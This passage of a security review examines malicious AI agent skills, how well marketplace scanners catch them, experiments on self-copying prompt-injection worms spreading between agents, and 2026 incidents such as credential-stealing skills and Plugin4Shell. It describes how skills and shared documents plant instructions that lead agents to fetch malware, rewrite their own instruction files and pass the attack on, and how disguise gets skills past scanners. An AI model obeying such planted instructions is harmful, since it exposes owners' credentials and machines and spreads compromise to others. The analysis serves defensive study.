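Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, which gives a coding agent a procedure for reviewing a skill. With the open model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. No marketplace in the study uses it. ClawHub's own scanner flagged none of the harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

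The mistakes show that the scanners have trouble judging the purpose of a skill's behaviour. More than a third of the findings behind the false alarms concerned access to credentials or local data. One scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent an access key to the phone service, although that service had issued the key and needs it to identify the customer. In most of the attacks that skill-vetter missed, the model detected the malicious behaviour but classified it as harmless or outside its task. Better rules for spotting suspicious code would do little to prevent either kind of mistake.

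Results for a single product vary greatly between tests, as they did when *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) also tested Cisco's scanner.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Settings | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
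| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Number of alerts | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Fixed settings, without a language model | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The testers scanned different skills, with different settings and thresholds for counting a skill as flagged. Any of these differences could explain much of the variation in their results, so a marketplace that reports only that it uses Cisco's scanner reveals little about how well it protects people.

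The choice of test skills can change which scanner looks best. Guo and colleagues compared 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Most of the malicious skills were synthetic, but 703 came from real marketplaces. Scoring VirusTotal on the real skills alone raised its detection rate by 66 percentage points and moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. One cryptocurrency-theft campaign dominates the real skills, so a tool that recognises it will score very well on them. The strongest tool built for skills caught 98.4% of attacks that used malicious code but did much worse on attacks that used written instructions.

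None of these results assumes that the attacker adapts to the scanner. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this case by disguising 1,613 real malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub without changing what the skills do. One method of disguise got more than 90% of the skills past each of eight scanners. Another got more than 80% past most of the scanners that rely on fixed rules, and 96% past one that combines rules with a language model.

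The attacker in this study can read each scanner's rules and prompts. That is realistic for open-source scanners, but the results may not carry over to the closed services that skills.sh uses. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, all 1,613 skills had already triggered an alert from some detector. This suits an experiment on disguise, which tests whether the alert can be removed. But the sample leaves out malicious skills that every scanner misses, so it can't show how many exist.

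Ji and colleagues then built SkillDetonate, a detector that runs a skill in a sandbox and monitors its use of files, programs and network connections. It caught 97% of the attacks in a set of 150 synthetic malicious skills, with a false-positive rate of 2%. On real malicious skills it caught 87%, and disguising them made little difference. The detection rate of the best rule-based scanner in the same comparison fell from 99% to 10% when the skills were disguised.

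Watching behaviour is the more promising approach, though it is slower. Each skill takes about two and a half minutes, so checking the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June would have taken one machine about 113 days, or 100 machines a little over a day, which is practical for a marketplace. The more serious problem is that SkillDetonate can only check what the agent does during the test. If the agent ignores a harmful instruction in the sandbox, the skill passes, even though another owner's agent may follow that instruction.

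### How many flagged skills are malicious

A detection rate and a false-positive rate do not by themselves tell an owner how worried to be about a flag. That also depends on how common malicious skills are. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flagged skills that are malicious = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in the January study, a marketplace with 100,000 skills would have 160 malicious skills and 99,840 others. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured, skill-vetter would flag 149 of the malicious skills and 6,290 of the others. Only 2.3% of the flagged skills, or about one in 43, would be malicious. In their test, 95.7% of the skills it flagged were malicious, because 60% of the test skills were malicious.

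The table repeats the calculation for two other detectors and for the shares that Snyk and Koi found on ClawHub. For SkillDetonate, it combines the detection rate on real skills with the false-positive rate from the synthetic test.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | If 0.16% of skills are malicious | If 1.9% are | If 11.9% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% of flags correct | 22% | 67% |
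| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.8% | 9% | 42% |
| SkillDetonate | 87% | 2% | 6.5% | 46% | 85% |

A scanner's flag can therefore be probably correct during a campaign like ClawHavoc and probably a false alarm a few months later. At the lowest share of malicious skills, a marketplace that blocked everything skill-vetter flagged would block about 42 innocent skills for every malicious one. Skill-vetter's false-positive rate would have to fall from 6.3% to about 0.15% for half of its flags to be correct at that share.

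Few of these tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. ClawHub's own scanner had no false alarms on 591 harmless skills, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. At that rate, it would flag about 500 harmless skills in the imaginary marketplace along with 12 malicious ones, so its flags would be no more reliable than skill-vetter's.

A flag can still be useful if a person follows it up. A reviewer would have to read about 625 randomly chosen skills to find a malicious one, but only about 43 of the skills that skill-vetter flags. A scanner with many false alarms is therefore much better for choosing what people should review than for deciding what to block.

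This calculation also depends on how a bad skill is defined. Xiong and Zhang asked two annotators to judge whether each of 180 ClawHub skills raised a concern that deserved human review, which is a much lower bar than malice. By that standard, between 51% and 75% of flags were correct, depending on the scanner. Most flags were correct because such skills were common, not because the scanners were especially accurate. The scanners' rates imply that about 39% of the skills in the pool deserved review. Even the most sensitive of the three scanners caught only 61% of the skills that the annotators would have flagged.

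### From a listing to a loss

Even a perfect count of malicious skills would not measure harm. Before a listed skill can hurt anyone, an owner has to install it, and the agent usually has to load its instructions and follow them. If no task calls for the skill, the agent may never load it. In ClawHavoc, the victim often also had to run the fake program by hand.

Download figures give some indication of how many people malicious skills could reach. ClawHub's 65,175 skills had about 62 million downloads by June. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 1% of skills had 21% of these downloads and the bottom half had 19%, or roughly 20,000 downloads per skill in the top group and 360 in the bottom half. One malicious skill in the top group could therefore reach as many people as more than 50 in the bottom half, so the number of malicious listings is a poor guide to their reach.

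Download counts don't measure installations, and they are easy to fake. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the people behind ClawHavoc inflated their skills' download counts and ratings to rank above legitimate skills. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's installation counts out of their analysis because those figures are too low. User reviews don't help much either, since 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment.

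Counts of listings can also understate the danger. They miss skills removed before researchers collected the data, and malicious skills are more likely than others to have been removed. Liu and colleagues had to drop 17% of the skills in their December audit because the underlying repositories had disappeared. Such counts also exclude private skills, and a skill that changes after its review may be counted as harmless.

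The counts establish that attackers publish malicious skills easily and in large numbers, mainly to steal credentials. This justifies treating a dishonest publisher as a realistic attacker in a threat model. Estimating the losses would require different data, such as how many owners installed each removed skill, how many of their agents loaded it, and which credentials were later misused. A marketplace could publish the number of installations, but the rest would have to come from the owners' machines and from victims.

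## Experiments on spread between agents

A malicious skill harms the owners who install it. If their agents pass the attack on, it can also reach people who never visited the marketplace. Since 2024, researchers have built self-copying attacks in closed test systems to test how far they can spread. In some tests an attack travelled through eight agents in a row, but results vary widely with the model, the route and the definition of an infected agent.

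### Early self-copying attacks

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's Morris II (2024) targeted email assistants that store incoming mail and look up related messages when drafting a new one, so text from one email can enter the model's input for another. The attacker only had to send an email. An assistant was infected if its store held the attacker's text and the model copied that text into outgoing mail. Zhang and colleagues present AgentWorm as an advance on Morris II, which they say never gained lasting control of the assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the text.

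Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection, from the same year, spread between agents that message each other directly. The attacker plants instructions in text that one agent reads. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent that receives the instructions passes the attack to the agents it deals with, so an infected agent is one that repeats the instructions to others. Gu and colleagues' Agent Smith (2024) used an altered image. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attacker puts the image into one agent's memory, and it spreads through a simulated population as agents interact in pairs. The image is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In this experiment, an infected agent carries the image and misbehaves because of it.

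By 2025, researchers were also studying such attacks on agents that work together. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* followed malicious instructions over several hops between collaborating agents and found that defences which slow the spread can also make the agents worse at collaborating. Lupinacci and colleagues studied attacks that exploit trust between agents to take over a whole computer. Such a takeover does not require self-copying text, so a group of agents could be safe from worms and still run an attacker's code. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, which uses a language model to work out how to break into ordinary computers.

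### AgentWorm on unmodified OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues ran several copies of OpenClaw on one machine, with separate settings and no shared files. A relay replaced the chat platforms. At the start of each trial, one agent was infected and another was clean. The researchers had prepared the malicious web pages and installed the malicious skills beforehand, and the agents then acted by themselves. The infected agent had up to three attempts to infect the clean one, with up to eight turns of conversation in each.

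The worm travelled through a web page, a skill or the text of a message. It carried one of three payloads, the harmful tasks it gives the victim: gathering information about the computer, wasting computing resources, or fetching further commands from the attacker. Each combination of route and payload was tested 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the worm was in the victim's instruction file, the payload left a trace on the disk after a restart, and the agent passed the worm on when it answered an ordinary request in a new channel.

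| Model | Web page | Skill | Text in the message | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The skill route succeeded most often, with an average of 82%. GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted the other routes in most trials but followed the skill about nine times in ten. The researchers installed the skills in advance, so the 82% doesn't account for the chance that a marketplace scanner catches the skill or an owner declines to install it.

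Zhang and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that the worm's success does not depend on its payload. The worm succeeded in 69% of 750 trials when it gathered information and 57% of 750 trials when it fetched orders, a gap too large to be due to chance. On the message route with GLM-5, success fell from 62% to 16%. For at least some models, success seems to depend on what a message asks for as well as how it arrives.

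In a further 90 trials, every infected instruction file still contained the worm after five restarts, and the payload ran again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

The researchers then tried Hermes Agent, a different framework made by Nous Research. Its scanner blocked the original malicious skills every time. After they adapted the skills to get past the scanner, the worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% through skills on OpenClaw. This is good evidence that the weakness is not specific to OpenClaw. But it is not an independent replication, because the same team ran both tests and the second used one model and a modified attack.

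### From one hop to an outbreak

If each hop from one agent to the next succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of k hops succeeds with probability p^k. A chain of five hops would succeed about 10% of the time at AgentWorm's overall rate of 63% (0.63^5 ≈ 0.10), and about 37% of the time at the skill route's rate of 82%.

Long chains therefore look unlikely, but an outbreak does not depend on any particular chain. If each compromised agent exposes c others, the expected number of new cases it causes is

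R = c × p

The spread tends to grow when R is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. With five contacts per agent and p at 63%, R is 5 × 0.63 = 3.15. One infected agent could then start 5^5 = 3,125 chains of five hops. About 10% of them would succeed, which gives about 310 newly infected agents at the fifth hop. At the same p, more than 1.6 contacts per agent is enough for growth.

The 63% is slightly too low for this purpose because it counts only agents that also ran the payload. Some agents refused to run it but still passed the worm on. Including them raises the average to 73%. For Kimi-K2.5, R with five contacts would then be 2.75 rather than the 2.0 that Zhang and colleagues calculated.

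The researchers use R to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Even if people cleaned half of the infected agents in every round of contacts, between 37% and 58% of agents would remain infected in the long run, depending on the model. However, the researchers assumed that each agent has five contacts per round, which they did not measure, and that agents mix freely. If agents met only in closed group chats of six, each agent would still have five contacts, but one infected agent could lead to at most five other infections. With one contact per round instead of five, the worm dies out in the researchers' projection at the same cleaning rate.

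Zhang and colleagues also tested chains directly, running 30 for each route with a limit of five hops. They appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the most easily infected model, so the table compares the chain results with that model's own trials.

| Route | Success with a single victim | Success per hop in a chain | Chance of five hops at the chain rate | Average chain length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
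| Web page | 66% | 86% | 47% | 4.1 |
| Skill | 91% | 96% | 82% | 4.8 |
| Text in the message | 96% | 74% | 22% | 3.0 |

For web pages, the chain rate is much higher than the single-victim rate. It is close to the 87% of single-victim trials in which the agent passed the worm on, so the chain tests may not have required the payload to run. The average chain lengths are hard to interpret because the researchers do not define them precisely. The reported averages are close to the 3.8, 4.6 and 3.0 that would result if the first hop always succeeded and later hops succeeded at the chain rate. If the first hop could also fail, the averages would be 3.3, 4.4 and 2.2.

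Spread through messages is one case where hops are not independent. Each agent rewrites the text for the next one, and the instructions become vaguer and less commanding, so later hops are more likely to fail than early ones. Web pages and skills deliver the same copy every time, so a constant p better describes spread through them.

An average p for a mixture of models is also misleading. If all the agents in a chain run the same model, the correct method is to raise each model's overall rate to the fifth power and then average the results. This gives a 17% chance of five hops instead of 10%, because most of the successful chains are among the easily infected models.

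Repeated attempts on one agent are not independent. The first attempt succeeded against GLM-5 in 48% of trials. If each later attempt had been as likely to succeed, at least 86% of GLM-5's instruction files would have contained the worm after three attempts. The measured share was 64%, probably because GLM-5 kept refusing the routes it had already refused.

Finally, agents may follow instructions from other agents on their team more readily than instructions from outsiders. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, controlling a team of robots, scored a perfect 100 for security against direct attacks. When the malicious instructions came through the robots' own messages, it scored 0.62 for infectiousness and 0.77 for obedience. A test in which an outsider attacks one agent can therefore badly underestimate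 p for every later hop.

### Spread through schedules and shared files

An agent can also spread an attack when nobody is talking to it. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three unnamed open-source frameworks. Their attacker posts text in a shared channel, and an agent saves some of it in a file that its scheduled runs read. The next run loads the text into the model's context, and the model sends it to other agents. The attack made three hops on each framework and three in a chain across frameworks, with no human involvement after the first message.

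How fast the attack spread depended mainly on the time between scheduled runs. At OpenClaw's usual interval of about 30 minutes, three hops would take at most about an hour and a half. Zha and Wang come closest to an independent check on AgentWorm, but their evidence is less detailed. They mostly report only whether each attack worked, and they give 100% success rates for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they don't say how many trials they ran in either case.

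*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates spread between agents that have no contact with each other. Each OpenClaw assistant has its own user and private memory, and the users exchange ordinary documents, one of which contains the attack. An assistant that reads that document may save the attack in its memory and later write it into another document, which somebody else's assistant then reads. In the main version, the attacker also runs an outside service that restores the full text of the attack, so the assistants do not have to remember it exactly.

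The researchers ran 36 simulated settings with 3 to 12 agents, twice for each of four models. They count an agent as infected with the goal if its memory holds what the attacker wants, and as fully infected if it also holds enough to spread the attack. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attacker's goal reached at least one agent in 80% of runs, a second hop in 57% and a fourth in 24%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 100%, 93% and 76%. In 65 of 69 runs with that model, the chain might have continued if the simulation had lasted longer or included more uninfected agents.

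After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that a chain continues from one hop to the next with probability 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures measure whether the attack goes any deeper in a run, so they differ from p in the formula for R, because an infected agent may have several chances to pass the attack on. For example, if three readers each had an independent 34% chance of infection, the chance of at least one infection would be 1 − 0.66^3, also about 0.71.

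In larger simulations with 30 agents and three infected documents at the start, the attack reached 60% to 80% of agents with GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agents infected early on passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The number of infections grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps, whereas AgentWorm projects that infections multiply until most agents have the worm. Agents that read an infected document usually became infected, but in most tests, most of the documents they read were clean.

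Agents also varied widely around this average. Of the infected agents, 53% infected no others, and the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps, and 22 of that run's 30 infections followed from it. If an owner cleaned an infected agent's memory, the agent could be reinfected as soon as it opened such a document again.

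Copies may also change as they spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set up chains of agents that meet in pairs, exchange messages and then lose their conversation history, keeping only their files. The researchers planted either an ideology or a harmful task in the first agent's persona file. In one chain, a belief in American dominance turned into an attachment to the kind of computer the agents ran on. The agents kept passing something on at the same rate, so a count of infections would not have shown that the attacker's message was gone.

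For harmful tasks, these researchers found that agents that saved the text in their persona file, which loads automatically, infected 55% of the agents they met. Those that saved it in another file infected only 17%, mostly because they never brought the subject up. Even among agents with an infected persona file, failures to pass the text on were about as common as failures caused by the other agent. A low success rate therefore doesn't always mean that the targets are resistant.

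### Warnings, sandboxes and public settings

The experiments give conflicting results on whether a written warning protects an agent. Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of warning, drawn from OpenClaw users' practice, on four of their models. General advice to be careful lowered AgentWorm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and adding an explicit ban on changing its own instruction files at others' request lowered it to 37%. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas, and their agents became almost completely immune. The warning remained effective when they searched for new attacks against the warned agents. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the infectious text.

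The results may disagree partly because the attacks spread by different routes. AgentWorm's skills were already installed, while Papadopoulos and colleagues used only messages. But AgentWorm's message route succeeded in 35% of trials against the strongest warning. The models, the attacks and the wording of the warnings also differed. Testing both warnings against both attacks on the same models would show which of these differences matter.

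Controls outside the model gave clearer results. Blocking shell commands stopped AgentWorm's payloads but not its spread, as described in the comparison of OpenClaw's threat models. OpenClaw's sandbox discards any changes to the instruction file when the session ends, which stopped the worm completely. This result follows from the design, so the trials mainly confirm that the sandbox works as intended. They do not show how much of an owner's ordinary work it would disrupt.

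Hardly any public OpenClaw configurations use a sandbox or restrict commands. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected settings from GitHub and could analyse 82 files. None enabled the sandbox and three restricted commands. Gateway authentication was required in 51, but it does not stop a worm that comes from permitted senders. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, so the true share of active deployments that use a sandbox could be as high as 23%, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. Complaints suggest one reason so few restrict commands. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before loosening the settings.

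Zha and Wang propose a stricter defence. It prevents an agent from reading a file back into its context after outside text has influenced the file, and it blocks risky actions after the agent has read anything untrusted. They prove that no worm of the kind they study can persist under these rules if the software monitors every relevant file and correctly tracks outside influence. They also report that the defence stopped all their attacks on one framework without disrupting legitimate work, but they give no measurements of that work. Their definition of a risky action includes sending a message to an external system. Taken literally, the rules would prevent an agent from answering the caterer's email after reading it, so the defence could block a lot of legitimate work.

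Checking what enters an agent's memory might be less disruptive. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that an existing classifier, which looks for instructions that did not come from the user, caught every memory infected by the main version of the paper's attack. The classifier also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions.

### What closed tests leave out

None of these experiments measures how often real agents meet or read each other's documents. The shape of the network matters as well as the number of contacts, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes simulations in which that shape affected how false information spread among agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to make their tests more realistic. Most of their attacks could not get past the first agent there, because other posts diluted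 the attack text and the agents were more suspicious of it. The researchers also found several attempts at self-spreading text on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

The tests also leave out people who might notice an attack. Zhang and colleagues accept that the worm would slow if a group member saw an agent asking others to change their instruction files and warned everyone. It is less clear that anyone would notice an attack hidden in an ordinary document. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that people can easily miss an agent's connections to outside services, and cites the OpenAI agents that operated inside Hugging Face's systems for days in July 2026 before anyone detected them.

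Defenders could disrupt AgentWorm's web and skill routes without cleaning agents one at a time, because every copy on a route depends on the same web address or marketplace listing. Blocking the address or removing the listing would make the next hop fail in every chain at once. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* has a similar weakness, because its main version needs the outside service to stay available. AgentWorm's projection leaves out such takedowns and assumes that people only clean a fixed share of infected agents in each round.

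A model that resists one attack may not resist the next, because attackers can adapt. *Share-Borne AI Virus* took 4,002 test jobs to find an attack that spread reliably with GPT-5.6 Luna. Its search with Grok 4.6 ended after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about 20% of runs reached a second hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to spread any of their harmful tasks, or even harmless ones tailored to it, in chains of paired agents, although benign ideologies did spread to it in a team of coding agents. Neither failure proves that the model is immune, but they suggest that some models would cost much more to attack. A self-copying attack may also not need a human designer. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that prompt injections which copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had emerged during its adversarial training,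 with no impact outside simulated tools.

Most of the tests used one framework and one model at a time, whereas real systems mix them. A mixture can slow an attack written for one model, but the attack may still spread through the whole system even if it would die out within each type of agent alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) shows this with invented numbers for two types of agent.

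| Each infected agent of this type | New infections of type A | New infections of type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type A | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Type B | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If type A agents could infect only each other, 100 cases would lead to 75, then 56, until the attack disappeared. It would disappear even faster among type B agents alone. But when the types mix, 100 infected type A agents lead to 75 type A cases and 40 type B cases, or 115 in total. The next two generations have about 126 and 138 cases. In the long run, each generation is about 9% larger than the last, because R for the whole mixture is the largest eigenvalue of the table, about 1.09.

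Filling in such a table for real agents would require data from many owners. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, an organisation cannot see or control the path of a compromise that starts in another organisation's agents. A company could record that one of its agents was infected without knowing which outside agent infected it or how many others that agent had reached.

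## Incident reports

Incidents from 2026 show where real attackers started and which protections they got past, whereas in the experiments on spread, researchers chose the starting point. Several of the best-known cases are demonstrations by security companies, which prove that an attack works but not that criminals have used it.

### Skills that changed after listing

For three weeks in July and early August 2026, the marketplace skills.sh listed a family of skills with instructions for agents to download and run a credential-stealing program. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, reconstructs the campaign from code changes, archived marketplace pages and test runs.

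On 2 July, an attacker copied the whole code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into a GitHub account with a nearly identical name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264 installs while its files were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document to the skills. It described the attacker's copy as the only supported version of Paperclip and included a command for the agent to download and run a credential-stealing program. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program searched 127 places for cloud credentials, access keys and similar secrets, then sent what it found to the attacker.

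Anyone who read the skills on 5 July would have found nothing wrong, and the skills kept the popularity they had gained while clean. Although the publisher was dishonest from the start, pinning would have protected owners who installed a skill before 11 July, but not those who installed it later.

The attacker also exploited the way skills load in stages. The main files described legitimate tasks and told the agent to open the setup document only if Paperclip wasn't available. Some skills contained no harmful command and only referred the agent to another skill that led to one. A reviewer who judged each skill separately could reasonably have passed most of the family.

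The same attacker was much less successful on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Defenders spotted one malicious package there in under two hours and another within an hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days and ranked eighth on its list of trending skills on the day they turned malicious. Zenity's researchers noticed them late on 1 August, while preparing a conference talk. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that owners still have to delete their own copies.

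The campaign's most quoted figure, 1.7 million installs, is Zenity's sum of Vercel's install counters for every skill in the family, not a count of victims. A person who installed several skills is counted several times. Several individual skills showed close to 300,000 installs, so six skills installed together 300,000 times would produce about the same total. Some of the installs date from before 11 July, and in others the agent may never have opened the setup document. Zenity's test runs confirmed that the attacker's server was delivering the program and that the program collected credentials, but Zenity does not know how many people lost credentials.

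### A harmless file with a changeable link

In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment with a malicious skill for AI agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the skill and the traces it left on GitHub. The skill was presented as a way to build a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, a Google design tool. Its instructions were for the agent to read the Stitch documentation first, treat it as the authority, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe observes that all of this would be sensible advice for a new tool. The only thing wrong was the link to the documentation, which led to a site that AIR controlled. AIR could therefore rewrite the page at any time without changing the skill's own files.

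Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. AIR put it on a popular marketplace, advertised it on Instagram and then changed the linked page. The new instructions were harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. AIR says the instructions reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

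Hoppe confirmed from GitHub that a reviewer had accepted the skill into a public collection, where its file was still available in September. The figure of 26,000 agents is AIR's own count. AIR's later report, *Plugin4Shell*, describes the experiment as having "seized control of over 26,000 agents". This overstates the evidence, because an agent that hands over an email address might still refuse to hand over a password. But an agent that installs software on instructions from an unknown web page is plainly in danger, and some of these agents would probably have followed a more harmful instruction.

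Pinning cannot stop this attack, since the pinned file stays the same when the linked page changes. A reviewer would have to treat the page as part of the skill and recheck it whenever it changed. Labeling web content as untrusted may not be enough either. On OpenClaw, the page would reach the model inside markers for outside content, but the skill's instructions to trust the page would carry the operator's authority. A threat model has to specify whether the markers or the instructions take precedence.

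### Version pins that agents did not check

A marketplace that reviews a plugin can pin it to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot. In a later report, on 17 September 2026, AIR said that four widely used coding agents did not ensure this: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

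*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the reviewed snapshot but never checked what they received. Three of them were vulnerable because of an ambiguity in Git, the software that stores the code. A Git branch, which is a named line of development, can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash, the identifier of a snapshot. If the two match, Git picks the branch. Somebody who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code and report that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result. One extra line of code would fix this by comparing the installed snapshot with the reviewed one and stopping if they differ.

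According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the attacker must have published the plugin or taken over its repository. The common form of the attack uses a branch name that looks like a hash. GitHub rejects such names, but the attack works on Bitbucket and on privately run servers. New installations are exposed immediately. Existing ones become exposed when the marketplace moves the plugin's pin to a newer version, because Claude Code and Codex by default update plugins in the background, without the owner clicking on anything.

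AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. As of late September, their responses depended partly on what each vendor considered its responsibility.

| Agent | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring it and will not fix it |

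GitHub replied that its platform already blocks the misleading names, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR's researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Their objection is sound, because GitHub's rule protects only the repositories that GitHub hosts. Google advises people to move to Antigravity, a newer agent without the pinning system that the attack exploits. This avoids the flaw, but Antigravity would then need another way to ensure that the installed plugin is the one somebody reviewed.

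The evidence is working test exploits against all four agents, not attacks on users. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are strong evidence that the flaw was real. AIR's wider claims deserve more caution because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter and says neither was affected. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, but Suwansathit and colleagues had already categorized 28 OpenClaw advisories about plugin and skill distribution, all from before mid-April.

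AIR's most useful point is that no marketplace can close the gap by itself, because the agent decides which code ends up on the machine. A threat model is incomplete if it specifies that plugins are pinned but not who checks the pin.

### The Axios compromise

Agents and plugins also depend on ordinary software libraries, which attackers can poison without interacting with a language model. Axios, which programs use to exchange data over the web, is one of the most popular libraries. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two poisoned versions of it after taking over its main developer's accounts.

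Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the day before releasing the poisoned Axios versions, the attacker placed another package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, disguised as a well-known cryptography library. The poisoned versions listed this package as a component, so npm installed it with them and automatically ran its installation script. The script downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine, then deleted itself and left a clean-looking file behind. The whole process took about 15 seconds.

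Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Hijack Axios npm Package to Spread RATs* reports that Google attributed the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. The attacker used a developer's stolen account to delete a public warning while the developer's colleague was trying to respond. The colleague lacked the authority to lock the account and had to appeal to npm.

Better checks on the release could have caught the attack. According to Datadog Security Labs, Axios normally publishes through an automated process on GitHub, but the attacker uploaded the poisoned versions directly. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) notes that the malicious component did not appear in the project's GitHub releases. By ThreatBook's timeline, Socket's automated system detected the attack about six minutes after the malicious component appeared. Even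 so, the poisoned versions stayed on npm for two to three hours, long enough to reach any machine that updated itself during the night.

The link to OpenClaw is real but thinly documented. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that the attack affected machines running OpenClaw. Its only evidence is that one security company detected the malicious code on "relevant endpoints", with no count given. Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* provides firmer evidence that the malware entered the wider ecosystem, because Sonatype found the malicious component in other npm packages with OpenClaw in their names.

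GitLab, which runs a database of security advisories, issued advisories for two such packages on the day of the attack. *GMS-2026-67* (2026) covers a package published under the name qqbrowser, and *GMS-2026-68* (2026) covers several versions of one published under the name shadanai. Neither advisory concerns OpenClaw's own release. Both describe the malicious code as "vendored", meaning that each package contained its own copy. An owner could therefore have avoided the poisoned Axios releases and still installed the malware, and removing those releases from npm would not have cleaned the packages.

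In September, attackers reached OpenClaw owners more directly by compromising the release process of MemTensor, a legitimate maker of memory software for agents, and publishing poisoned versions of its OpenClaw plugin, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), a summary of a news report. The malware stole credentials and received the text of the user's prompts. It started when the agent looked something up in its memory or whenever the agent's gateway started, including after the owner restarted the machine.

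NIST's request for information would probably exclude most of this as ordinary software risk. Suwansathit and colleagues could place the MemTensor plugin under plugin distribution, but they have no separate attack surface for a library several levels down in a plugin's dependencies. Whether the risk counts as ordinary software risk hardly matters to the owner, because a thief who controls the machine can read everything the agent can without having to manipulate the model.

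### One agent triggering another

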